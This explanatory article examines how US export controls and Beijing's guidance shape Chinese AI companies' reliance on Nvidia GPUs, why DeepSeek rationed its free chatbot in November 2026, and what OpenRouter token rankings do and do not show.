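# How Chinese AI companies are reducing their reliance on US GPUs after DeepSeek's November 2026 usage limits

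## Why have Chinese AI companies depended on US GPUs?

Chinese AI companies have relied from the start on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, a US chip designer. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw computer graphics, but GPUs also suit neural networks because they do many calculations in parallel, and neural networks mostly perform very large multiplications. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which Nvidia GPUs Chinese companies may buy. The restrictions have pushed these companies towards chips from domestic makers, especially Huawei, and towards models that need less computing power for each answer. Computing power is still short, and in mid-November 2026 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company and one of China's best-known AI developers, limited free use of its chatbot because it didn't have enough.

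### What an AI chip does

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and the arithmetic that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. Training sets the parameters. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both run on AI chips, a term that includes GPUs and processors built only for AI, such as Huawei's Ascend line.

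Training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 250 billion operations for each token of text, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers. The text ran to 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. One GPU of the kind DeepSeek used would have needed about three hundred years. Developers therefore train each model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results constantly.

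A chip's usefulness depends on how fast it can access memory as well as how fast it calculates. When a model receives a request, the chips first process the prompt's tokens in parallel, so calculating speed is usually the limit. They then generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must again fetch parameters from memory, along with the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that save the model from reprocessing the earlier part of the conversation. The chips do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so their calculating units are left idle until more data arrives. Zhao and colleagues write that memory access becomes the main bottleneck at this stage.

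*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service processed about 4,000 tokens of new prompt text per second on each Nvidia H800 GPU, but generated only 1,850 tokens of output per second.

This is why AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Even good chips have little of it. The H800 has 80 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3 keeps about 70 kilobytes of KV cache per token, so a single conversation of 100,000 tokens fills about 7 gigabytes. Zhao and colleagues estimate that models' demand for memory grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory grows by less than 50%.

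The links between chips matter just as much for models of DeepSeek's type. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the parameters for each token: 37 billion out of 671 billion. The experts are separate blocks of parameters on different chips, so every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back again, layer after layer. Zhao and colleagues worked out what this costs in an idealised system where each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. A token consists of about 7,000 numbers at this point. It goes out to nine experts at one byte per number and returns at two bytes, over a network that carries 50 gigabytes a second:

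(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

Each layer takes twice that, and V3 has 61 layers, so each token takes 14.76 milliseconds, which limits any one user to 67 tokens a second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system links 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes a second, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens a second. The difference between the two limits comes entirely from the speed of the links between GPUs. Both limits are theoretical, and real systems fall short of them.

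Most users don't operate this hardware themselves. They use a chatbot, or their programs call the model through an API, a paid interface that usually charges by the token. Some developers also publish their models' parameters so that others can run them on their own machines. DeepSeek-V3 is one of these open-weight models. Anyone can download it, but running it requires chips with enough memory and software that works on those chips.

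### Nvidia's hardware lead and CUDA

Nvidia leads on all of these counts, and Chinese chip designers have not caught up even with its older products. The H200 is no longer Nvidia's newest AI chip, but it has capabilities that Chinese alternatives have yet to match, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report of 6 November carried by AsiaOne. The report adds that the H200 is especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software.

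Chinese AI companies have also depended on Nvidia's software. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, includes libraries of ready-made routines for multiplying large tables of numbers and moving data between chips. AI researchers have built on it for well over a decade, and any company that buys Nvidia's chips can use that work. With another maker's chips, a company has to check every routine its models rely on, rewrite some of them, and then find out why the resulting code runs slowly.

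A company that tunes its software to get more out of Nvidia's chips may become more dependent on them. DeepSeek's engineers tailored their software to Nvidia's hardware more closely than most. They trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones to save memory and time. The H800's multiplication units keep only 13 fraction bits when they add up the products of 8-bit numbers, which can make the training of a large model unstable, so the engineers wrote routines that add more precisely. They also assigned up to 20 of each GPU's internal processors to handling network traffic during training. This kind of tuning is of little use on anything other than an H800.

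In a July 2024 interview quoted in Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Nvidia owed its position to the efforts of whole Western technology communities and industries. He thought Chinese chips had stalled because they lacked such a community. One is hard to build because programmers write for the chips that people already use.

### The first export controls and the chips for China

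The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, issued its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, along with controls on the equipment for making them. The original rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links between chips. It sold China the A800 and then the H800, which were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia cut the H800's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. It also reduced the chip's performance in a form of high-precision arithmetic that matters more to scientific computing than to AI.

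BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated far more slowly but kept fast memory. Mok reports that it worked less well for training but could still run inference. This fits, because generating answers depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed.

### DeepSeek-V3 as the starting point

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the US export rule of October 2023. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s and puts the full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost $5.576 million.

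By comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower performance, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the faster H100 (*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025), eleven times as many. The paper concludes that export controls cannot completely stop a country from developing models near the frontier.

V3's well-known cost figure leaves out the purchase of the hardware and, according to the technical report, earlier research and trial runs. Mok, relying on reports of the company's disclosures, puts DeepSeek's holdings at 10,000 A100s and 50,000 H800s, many times what the final run used. Liang began accumulating Nvidia chips as early as 2021. V3 is good evidence that a Chinese company could do a great deal with a limited number of US chips, but it is no evidence that one could do without them, because DeepSeek both trained the model and served it to users on H800s.

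DeepSeek designed V3's training network to connect as many as 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call policy and regulatory constraints. Liang has said that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money.

### What Nvidia may sell to China in December 2026

The US has since both tightened and loosened its export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The US government also began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in July to grant licences.

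The larger change concerned the H200, a full-strength chip rather than a reduced version for China. After a 2025 summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, sets out the terms. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications one by one, subject to security conditions. The chips are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, on their way to China. The US government has approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

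Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China. As of early December, US rules allow Chinese companies on the approved list to buy H200s, but Nvidia has no current plans to ship any.

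Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain under US export controls. Nvidia can still offer Chinese companies the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered millions of them.

BIS has also moved to stop Chinese companies getting round the controls by renting US chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said its new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, was meant to align the treatment of remote access with the existing limits on physical shipments. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the main provision requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent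 company, in China.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek used almost three times as many comparable chips to train V3. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Many sales to US-owned operators in those countries are exempt.

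### What Beijing has told Chinese firms

The Chinese government wants domestic companies to buy domestic chips, and it too has restricted access to Nvidia's. In July 2026, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

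The first H200s entered China in August under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's US licence allowed it up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports.

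These accounts come largely from unnamed sources, and the two Chinese ministries concerned did not respond to Reuters, so the exact wording of the guidance is uncertain, though its direction is consistent across the reports. Under this guidance, a change in US policy alone would not bring Nvidia's chips back to China in large numbers.

### Three meanings of independence

Beijing's guidance treats training and inference differently, and there are technical reasons to do so. "China doing without US GPUs" can mean any of three things.

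Running models is the easiest work to move off US chips, because it divides into many separate jobs that each need a moderate number of chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that DeepSeek's service used groups of 32 H800s to read prompts and groups of 144 to write answers. A company can move one group's work to Chinese chips and see how they perform while the rest stays on Nvidia's.

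Training models without US chips is harder than running them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs that worked on a single computation for nearly two months. In such a computation, slow links between chips delay the whole cluster, and small arithmetic errors can spoil the model. The software also has to adjust the model's parameters as well as answer requests. A model that runs on Huawei's chips may therefore still have been trained on Nvidia's, and an announcement that it "supports" Chinese hardware usually means only that it can run inference on that hardware.

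In the strictest sense, self-reliance means making chips without foreign tools or parts. A processor designed in China still needs a factory, the machines inside it and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and US controls apply to all three. Nvidia doesn't meet this standard either, since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. But Nvidia can rely on TSMC, while US rules largely prevent Chinese designers of advanced AI chips from using such factories.

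## What did DeepSeek limit in November 2026, and why was it short of computing power?

On Sunday 15 November 2026, users of DeepSeek's app and website began finding that they couldn't continue old conversations. DeepSeek told them in a pop-up notice that it lacked the computing power. By the next day, users were also reporting a daily quota and a cap on message length. The limits applied to the free chatbot, which had about 130 million monthly users in October.

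### The limits

DeepSeek stopped users from sending new messages in long conversations that had been idle for some time. The limit was seven days for most users but only 72 hours for some, Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reported. Users could still open and read the old chats, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开始限额了，这里是一份最全“搬家”手册* (2026), a guide to moving chat histories by the technology desk of the news site ifeng. DeepSeek suggested that users export the history and use it in another app.

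DeepSeek caps a single message at about 40,000 Chinese characters, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). It has not published the size of the daily quota, but some users used it up in less than two hours and had to wait until the next day. People who ask a few questions a day would hardly notice the limits, which mostly affect those who revise papers, work through long documents or keep up a role-play for weeks.

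The new limits did not cover the paid API, which has its own rules. On 13 November, two days before the first notices, DeepSeek opened its app's web search, file reading and voice functions to API customers and published the code for a ready-made chat program. Users with an exported history can therefore keep using the same models by paying per token, though setting this up takes more effort than opening the app.

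When Yicai Global reported on the limits on 17 November, DeepSeek had not published a unified policy or disclosed whether it would lift them. But it had already prepared for quotas. On 14 November, the technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported in *DeepSeek前端代码出现“额度耗尽”提示，开发者猜测将首次推出C端付费方案* (2026) that developers had found code in DeepSeek's web page that checked each user's remaining quota every five minutes and contained a message for users who had run out. The code also referred to a "Coding Plan", which led to speculation that DeepSeek would soon sell subscriptions.

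The main change since then came in late November, when DeepSeek updated its Android app to show what each exchange would cost at API rates, according to *DeepSeek APP收费信号* (2026), a report carried by the financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). Some website users got the same display. DeepSeek still doesn't charge these users, and coverage at the end of November mentioned no relaxation of the limits.

DeepSeek had restricted free use once before, on a smaller scale. In May 2026 it limited how quickly free users could repeat a request and stopped them from uploading files in the chatbot's expert mode. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026), an article from the 21st Century Business Herald, interprets the May rules as a trial measure against people who ran automated programs through the free service to avoid paying for the API. The November limits also apply to ordinary conversations. An employee of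 a Shanghai start-up told the newspaper that the new limits would rule out many common office tasks in the free chatbot, such as translating a report or checking a complete set of code.

### Why an idle conversation is costly to resume

Blocking idle conversations can save computing power because a language model has no memory of its own between messages. Each time the user sends a message, the service has to give the model the entire conversation again, and the model needs intermediate results for every earlier token before it can produce the next one.

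In an active conversation, the service loads most of those results from the KV cache and processes only the new message. *Context Caching*, DeepSeek's guide for API customers, explains that the company keeps this cache on disk and can reuse it only if the new request begins with exactly the same text as the stored one. DeepSeek deletes caches that are no longer in use, usually after "a few hours to a few days".

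If the user comes back after that, the chips have to process the whole conversation from the first token, even if the new message is a single word. This creates a fresh cache, so the next messages take little computing power again.

DeepSeek could avoid it by keeping every cache for longer, but the cache for a long conversation with V3 takes up several gigabytes. Newer model designs need less space.

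差评's *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026), a commentary by the technology outlet Chaping, estimates that a "hello" in a 200,000-character chat that has been idle for a week costs DeepSeek as much as 15 to 40 ordinary turns in the same chat. API prices offer a way to check this. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud computing company, lists the off-peak prices of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model as $0.15 per million input tokens without a cache, $0.003 with one, and $0.60 per million output tokens. If a Chinese character takes about 0.6 tokens, the conversation has 120,000 tokens, and reading it costs:

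without a cache: 120,000 × $0.15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.018

with a cache: 120,000 × $0.003 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00036

An ordinary turn also includes an answer. With a 1,400-token answer, the turn costs $0.0012 in total, so reviving the chat costs as much as 15 such turns. With a 150-token answer, the turn costs $0.00045, so reviving the chat costs as much as 40 turns. The published range is therefore plausible for answers of normal length.

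The result depends heavily on the ratio between the two input prices. V4.1 Flash's price for uncached input is 50 times its price for cached input. For the larger V4 Pro, DeepSeek has listed an uncached price 120 times the cached price, and the same calculation gives 32 to 92 turns. The number of tokens per character matters much less. At one token per character, the range for V4.1 Flash would be about 21 to 43 turns.

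Two of the estimate's assumptions are weaker. The first is that DeepSeek's prices reflect what the computation costs it, although a company can set prices for other reasons. The second is that DeepSeek deletes its free chatbot's caches on the same schedule as its API's, but the guide covers only the API. Reviving a long, idle chat costs less than two US cents at API prices, so even if the estimate is right, the total saving depends on how many people return to such chats. DeepSeek has published nothing about that.

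The Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报) report *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026) offers a different explanation. It cites an analysis that idle conversations take up scarce GPU memory and that DeepSeek wanted to free it for active users. This fits less well with DeepSeek's guide, which describes a cache on disk. DeepSeek (2024) has presented cheap disk storage as the system's main advantage since introducing it. The limit on idle chats probably saves computation more than memory.

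### Demand and outages in autumn 2026

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026. In the week of 14 September, the model handled 15.8 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models and counts only its own traffic, according to *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026), a report by the business news organisation 第一财经 (Yicai). Eight weeks later, in the week of 9 to 15 November, the model's "1017" version handled 59.2 trillion tokens, 3.7 times as many and more than any other model on the service, the report says. The first limits appeared on 15 November.

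Some growth figures in the press are less reliable. Another IT Home report, *算力承压* (2026), gives 33.6 trillion tokens for the week of 19 to 25 October, up 801% from the week before. That would put the previous week at under 4 trillion, far below the September figure. The most likely explanation is that OpenRouter had just begun to count the 1017 version as a separate model.

Much of the new demand comes from agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. An agent plans, calls other software, checks the result and repeatedly rereads its own history. The 21st Century Business Herald cites measurements by the US company Anthropic in which a typical agent task used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a task shared among several agents used about 15 times as many. The newspaper gives the example of WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, which had 32 million monthly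 users in September, more than seven times as many as a quarter earlier.

Tencent and other cloud companies run their own copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models for such services. According to the newspaper, they generally send requests to DeepSeek's API when those copies are at capacity. DeepSeek's servers then receive the overflow at the busiest times.

DeepSeek doesn't publish its total capacity, so the evidence that supply fell behind demand comes mainly from its outages. The most serious one this autumn lasted from 8:11 a.m. to 1:04 p.m. Beijing time on Thursday 15 October. It affected only part of the service at first, but the chatbot stopped completely at 9:08, according to 송 (2026) in *딥시크 4시간 50분 먹통*, on the Korean news site Wikitree. The APIs for V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash also failed, as did access to DeepSeek's models through WorkBuddy and OpenRouter. DeepSeek refunded, as credit,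 everything its API customers had spent in the previous week. Some received a few cents and others more than 1,000 yuan (about $150), according to 刘 (2026) in *宕机近5小时，DeepSeek发放补偿，有人领到上千元*, published by Yicai.

DeepSeek did not disclose the cause. Industry observers suspected a lack of computing power, but in its apology, which 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek发布补偿通知* (2026) reproduces in full, DeepSeek promised to find and remove "single-point dependencies", meaning components whose failure can stop the whole service. This sounds more like a design fault than a simple lack of chips, although heavy load can expose such a fault. A second large outage followed on 7 November.

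The API for V4.1 Flash was available 99.46% of the time from August to October, according to DeepSeek's status page. IT Home converts this to 47.3 hours of downtime a year. Downtime over the three months was about 12 hours, and the October outage alone could account for around 40% of that. The availability figure calls for caution because the period begins more than a month before DeepSeek released the model.

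Reports based on the same status page disagree about how many outages DeepSeek had between the start of October and mid-November. Yicai counted at least five, IT Home eight and the Southern Metropolis Daily ten. The highest count includes periods when the service was slow or only some requests failed, and most of those incidents lasted minutes. For the whole year, the 21st Century Business Herald counted 57 incidents of all sizes. It also called the October outage the longest since DeepSeek's founding, but Wikitree mentions one of about 12 hours in March.

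### Shortage, priorities and consumer revenue

DeepSeek's only explanation to users was that it lacked computing power. Liang Wenfeng had said much the same to investors at a meeting that lasted nearly four hours. A transcript spread online in July 2026, so several outlets date his remarks to that month, but 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, found that the meeting took place in May. An institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed to them that the transcript was genuine, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it.

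Liang told the investors that computing power was the biggest problem in AI. He said his team knew which direction to take and how to train the models but didn't have the resources. He attributed the gap between Chinese and US AI mainly to resources and hardly at all to talent. 林 (2026) reported in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* that DeepSeek had chosen the size of its models according to the computing power it had. Liang did not think a model of that size was big enough.

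According to the transcript, DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 "H" chips, presumably Nvidia's H100 generation, which is roughly a tenth or a twentieth of what leading US companies have. That is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 H800s in Mok's account of DeepSeek's holdings. The transcript may be wrong. 虎嗅's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), which published it in full, warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text, an AI had edited it, and the numbers might contain errors.

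Money was not the immediate obstacle to getting more computing power. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first round of outside funding. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan and Tencent about 10 billion, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). In October, Chinese media reported a second round of about 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 institutions, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. Investors expected most of the new money to go into computing infrastructure.

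DeepSeek introduced the limits only weeks later because turning money into working chips takes much longer. US rules restrict what it can buy from Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand in China. Chaping cites a September Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. No part of that data centre will be in use before the end of 2027.

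An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek might have to choose between training models, serving paying API customers and offering free chat. The limits fit this account well, since they applied only to people who don't pay. DeepSeek's annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by October, with almost all of it coming from the API and none from free chat. Liang told investors that DeepSeek set its API prices so that new equipment would pay for itself in about ten months.

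He also said that doubling the API price would have little effect on how many tokens customers used. If he is right, DeepSeek can't easily reduce the load by charging more. Since August, it has tried to spread the load instead by charging API customers more at peak times. There is less evidence that training took priority over free chat, because DeepSeek has not published how it divides its chips between training and inference.

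Liang's lack of interest in consumer revenue helps explain why DeepSeek chose limits over a subscription. He described both consumer and business products as by-products of pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. He compared today's commercial opportunities to sesame seeds and the later prize to a watermelon. He said DeepSeek had put little effort into its chatbot and at one point had barely wanted to keep the users it had. A company with that attitude has little reason to protect free users when its chips are busy. The new cost display suggests that the attitude may be changing, or at least that DeepSeek wants users to know how much they use.

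Many users who complained asked DeepSeek to let them pay. A fixed monthly fee might not have helped, though, because the heaviest users would still have needed the same chips. OpenAI and Anthropic can buy Nvidia's best chips freely, yet Chaping points out that OpenAI lost money on its $200-a-month plan in early 2025 and that Anthropic introduced weekly limits for its subscribers later that year. One person on a $200 plan had used 11 billion tokens, worth about $35,000 at API prices.

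These explanations are compatible, and the shortage is the most basic, since DeepSeek would hardly need to ration free chat if it had chips to spare. But the limits alone don't show which chips it was short of, and DeepSeek spoke only of "computing power," without naming Nvidia or Huawei. It has long relied on Nvidia's GPUs, while Beijing wants companies to use Chinese processors for inference. DeepSeek may have had too few Nvidia GPUs, received Huawei's Ascend chips late or in insufficient numbers, or reserved one kind of chip for training. Liang's remarks suggest that a shortage of Chinese chips was part of the problem. He told investors that the main obstacle to using them was no longer software but how many the factories could make.

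## What does the OhmyNews analysis say, and what do its usage figures show?

In November 2026 the South Korean news site OhmyNews published an analysis that lists four ways Chinese AI companies are reducing their reliance on US GPUs. It also cites OpenRouter usage figures for the third week of November, when seven Chinese models accounted for 89% of the tokens that the platform's ten most-used models handled, and DeepSeek alone accounted for 53.5%.

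Both figures closely match other reports of OpenRouter's data. But they are shares of the top ten, which handle only about 70% of the platform's traffic. They also measure how much developers use Chinese models, which can run on Nvidia GPUs, so high usage is weak evidence that Chinese companies need fewer US chips.

### How OpenRouter counts tokens

OpenRouter ranks models each week by the number of tokens they handle. According to Yicai's report of 26 October, a model's figure includes both the tokens in the prompts it received and the tokens it wrote. The tokens it wrote include reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. News reports usually give one total for the leading Chinese models, another for the leading US models, and a third for the whole platform.

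Readers can easily take these sums for national totals. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for US models in the week of 5 to 11 October. The platform's total was 172 trillion:

172 − 86.74 − 18.97 ≈ 66 trillion

The Chinese and American sums probably cover only the top of the ranking, and the remaining 66 trillion tokens, 39% of the total, probably went to less popular models, many of them Chinese or American. If the sums covered every model, that 39% would have gone to models from other countries, which is hard to believe because few other countries have widely used models.

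The individual figures support this. The five most-used models that week were all Chinese and together handled 81.8 trillion tokens. If 86.74 trillion were the total for every Chinese model on the platform, the rest would have handled less than 5 trillion combined, about as much as a single model near the bottom of the top nine would.

The growth rates in the same article also suggest that the sums are incomplete. The sum for Chinese models rose by 51% in a week, or about 29 trillion tokens, while the whole platform grew by only 6 trillion. If the sums were complete, usage of models from outside the two countries would have fallen by about 26 trillion tokens that week. A sum of only the top nine models can rise this much without such a fall, because a model that enters the top nine adds all its tokens to the sum.

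Yicai's report on the week of 19 to 25 October states that its Chinese total covers models in the top nine, which removes most of the doubt about the method.

### Which week OhmyNews describes

"The third week of November" could mean two weeks in 2026. The month began on a Sunday, so with weeks that start on Monday, its first week had only one day. The third week is 9 to 15 November if that partial week counts, or 16 to 22 November if only full weeks do.

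OhmyNews's figures don't match those for the later week. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports that six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111.16 trillion tokens that week and three US models handled 19.21 trillion. Two of the six were DeepSeek's, V4.1-Flash-1017 with 65 trillion and the earlier V4.1 Flash with 15.4 trillion. Chinese models therefore had 85% of the top nine's tokens, which is lower than OhmyNews's figure, and DeepSeek had 62%, which is much higher.

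The same article gives the change in each figure from the week before, which makes it possible to work out the figures for 9 to 15 November:

Chinese models: 111.16 ÷ (1 − 0.0667) ≈ 119.1 trillion

US models: 19.21 ÷ 1.2953 ≈ 14.8 trillion

DeepSeek's two models: 65 ÷ 1.16 + 15.4 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 71.6 trillion

In the week of 9 to 15 November, the top nine handled about 133.9 trillion tokens. Chinese models handled 88.9% of them and DeepSeek 53.5%. These shares almost exactly match the OhmyNews figures, so OhmyNews very probably means that week, which ended on the day DeepSeek's first usage limits appeared.

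The match is slightly less exact than it looks, because OhmyNews refers to the top ten models and this calculation uses the top nine. An earlier Yicai report also gave V4.1-Flash-1017 59.2 trillion tokens for the week, while the growth rate implies 56 trillion; the reporters may have read the ranking at different times. If the tenth model was also Chinese and handled 3.7 trillion tokens, as the tenth model did a week later, the Chinese share stays at 89%. DeepSeek's share is 52% with the lower figure for its main model and 54% with the higher one.

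The week of 23 to 29 November is a weaker candidate. Chinese models had 90% of the top ten's tokens, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 alone had 54%. But DeepSeek's other model ranked third, which brings the company's share to between 58% and 63%. OpenRouter also didn't publish that week's data until 30 November.

The table shows how the figures, in trillions of tokens, changed over the autumn. The September row comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and the last row comes from 刘's *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (2026). The row for 9 to 15 November uses the calculation above. The last row covers the top ten and the others cover the top nine, although the top-nine coverage is an inference for the first two weeks.

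| Week in 2026 | Whole platform | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models | Chinese share of the leading models | Leading Chinese models' share of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 74% | 48% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 82% | 50% |
| 19–25 October | 188 | 93.5 | 22.5 | 81% | 50% |
| 9–15 November | 194 | 119.1 | 14.8 | 89% | 61% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 85% | 53% |
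| 23–29 November | 252 | 165.9 | 18.3 | 90% | 66% |

### Chinese models' share of all traffic

In the week that OhmyNews most likely describes, the leading Chinese models handled about 61% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and DeepSeek's two models handled about 37%. A week later, the leading Chinese models' share was 53%.

These percentages are minimums because they leave out Chinese models below the top nine. In the week of 16 to 22 November, about 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine. The true Chinese share that week would be 53% if none of those models were Chinese and 91% if all of them were. For 9 to 15 November, the range is 61% to 92%. The 89% figure lies inside both ranges, but it is a share of the leading models only. For it to hold across the whole platform, nearly all the other models would have to be Chinese.

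The models ranked below the top ten matter because there are so many of them. The tenth-ranked model handled about 3.7 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 November. No lower-ranked model can have handled more, so at least 21 of them must have handled the remaining traffic.

Even with this uncertainty, the change over a year is very large. OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in a week in late November 2025, when MiniMax's M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In the last full week of November 2026, it handled 252 trillion. The three US models in the top ten handled more than twice as many tokens that week as all models had a year earlier. Chinese models therefore gained their lead mainly by taking most of the new traffic, while use of US models grew much more slowly.

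One reason is price. In October, Yicai reported an industry view that companies still pay for the best models when a task is valuable or risky, but care more about cost for routine work, which they have a lot of. At the end of November, the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was eleventh, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Developers evidently find many uses for models well below the top.

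### What the platform leaves out

OpenRouter counts only its own traffic, so the ranking leaves out requests sent directly to a developer's API or through cloud companies, private installations, or consumer apps and websites. For DeepSeek, this excludes its free chatbot and the copies of its models that Tencent and other companies run for their own services.

The omissions could distort the comparison in either direction. Large companies often buy US models through a cloud provider or directly from the developer, and the ranking includes none of that traffic. It presumably also excludes most use inside China, since Chinese companies can buy access from domestic developers without a foreign intermediary. OpenRouter's users chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they may be more sensitive to price than other customers.

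Much of the demand on OpenRouter comes from outside China. In July 2026, Chinese models handled about 58% of the tokens that US companies sent through the platform, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！* (2026). That share had tripled since mid-January and briefly reached 63% in the first week of July. In early 2025 it was below 10%, while US models had about 80%. DeepSeek had become US companies' most popular choice in the months before July. The ranking is therefore good evidence that Chinese models have found foreign customers, but much weaker evidence of how much AI work is done in China or how many chips that work needs.

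A new model can also change the ranking quickly. 송 (2026) reported in *Z.AI 스텔스 모델 옥스 알파, 딥시크 사용량 두 배 앞지르며 오픈라우터 1위* that a model called Ox Alpha rose to first place in August 2026, with twice DeepSeek's usage. The Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had released it anonymously. AI companies sometimes do this to see how developers respond before the official launch. If such a model is free, developers can send it far more work than they would pay for, and the ranking counts free and paid tokens equally.

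The Chinese total can also fall while the main Chinese models are growing. It dropped by 7% between the weeks of 9 to 15 and 16 to 22 November, even though V4.1-Flash-1017 grew by 16% and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 Flash by 3%. In the first week, DeepSeek's two models and GLM 5.3 Flash had roughly 83 trillion of the 119 trillion tokens, which left about 36 trillion for other leading Chinese models. In the second week, the others had under 19 trillion, including 10.2 trillion for Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4 flash, released on 16 November. Some models must have lost a lot of traffic or dropped out of the top nine. A single week's share, including the 89%, therefore depends partly on which models enter or leave the top nine.

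### Tokens, money and computing power

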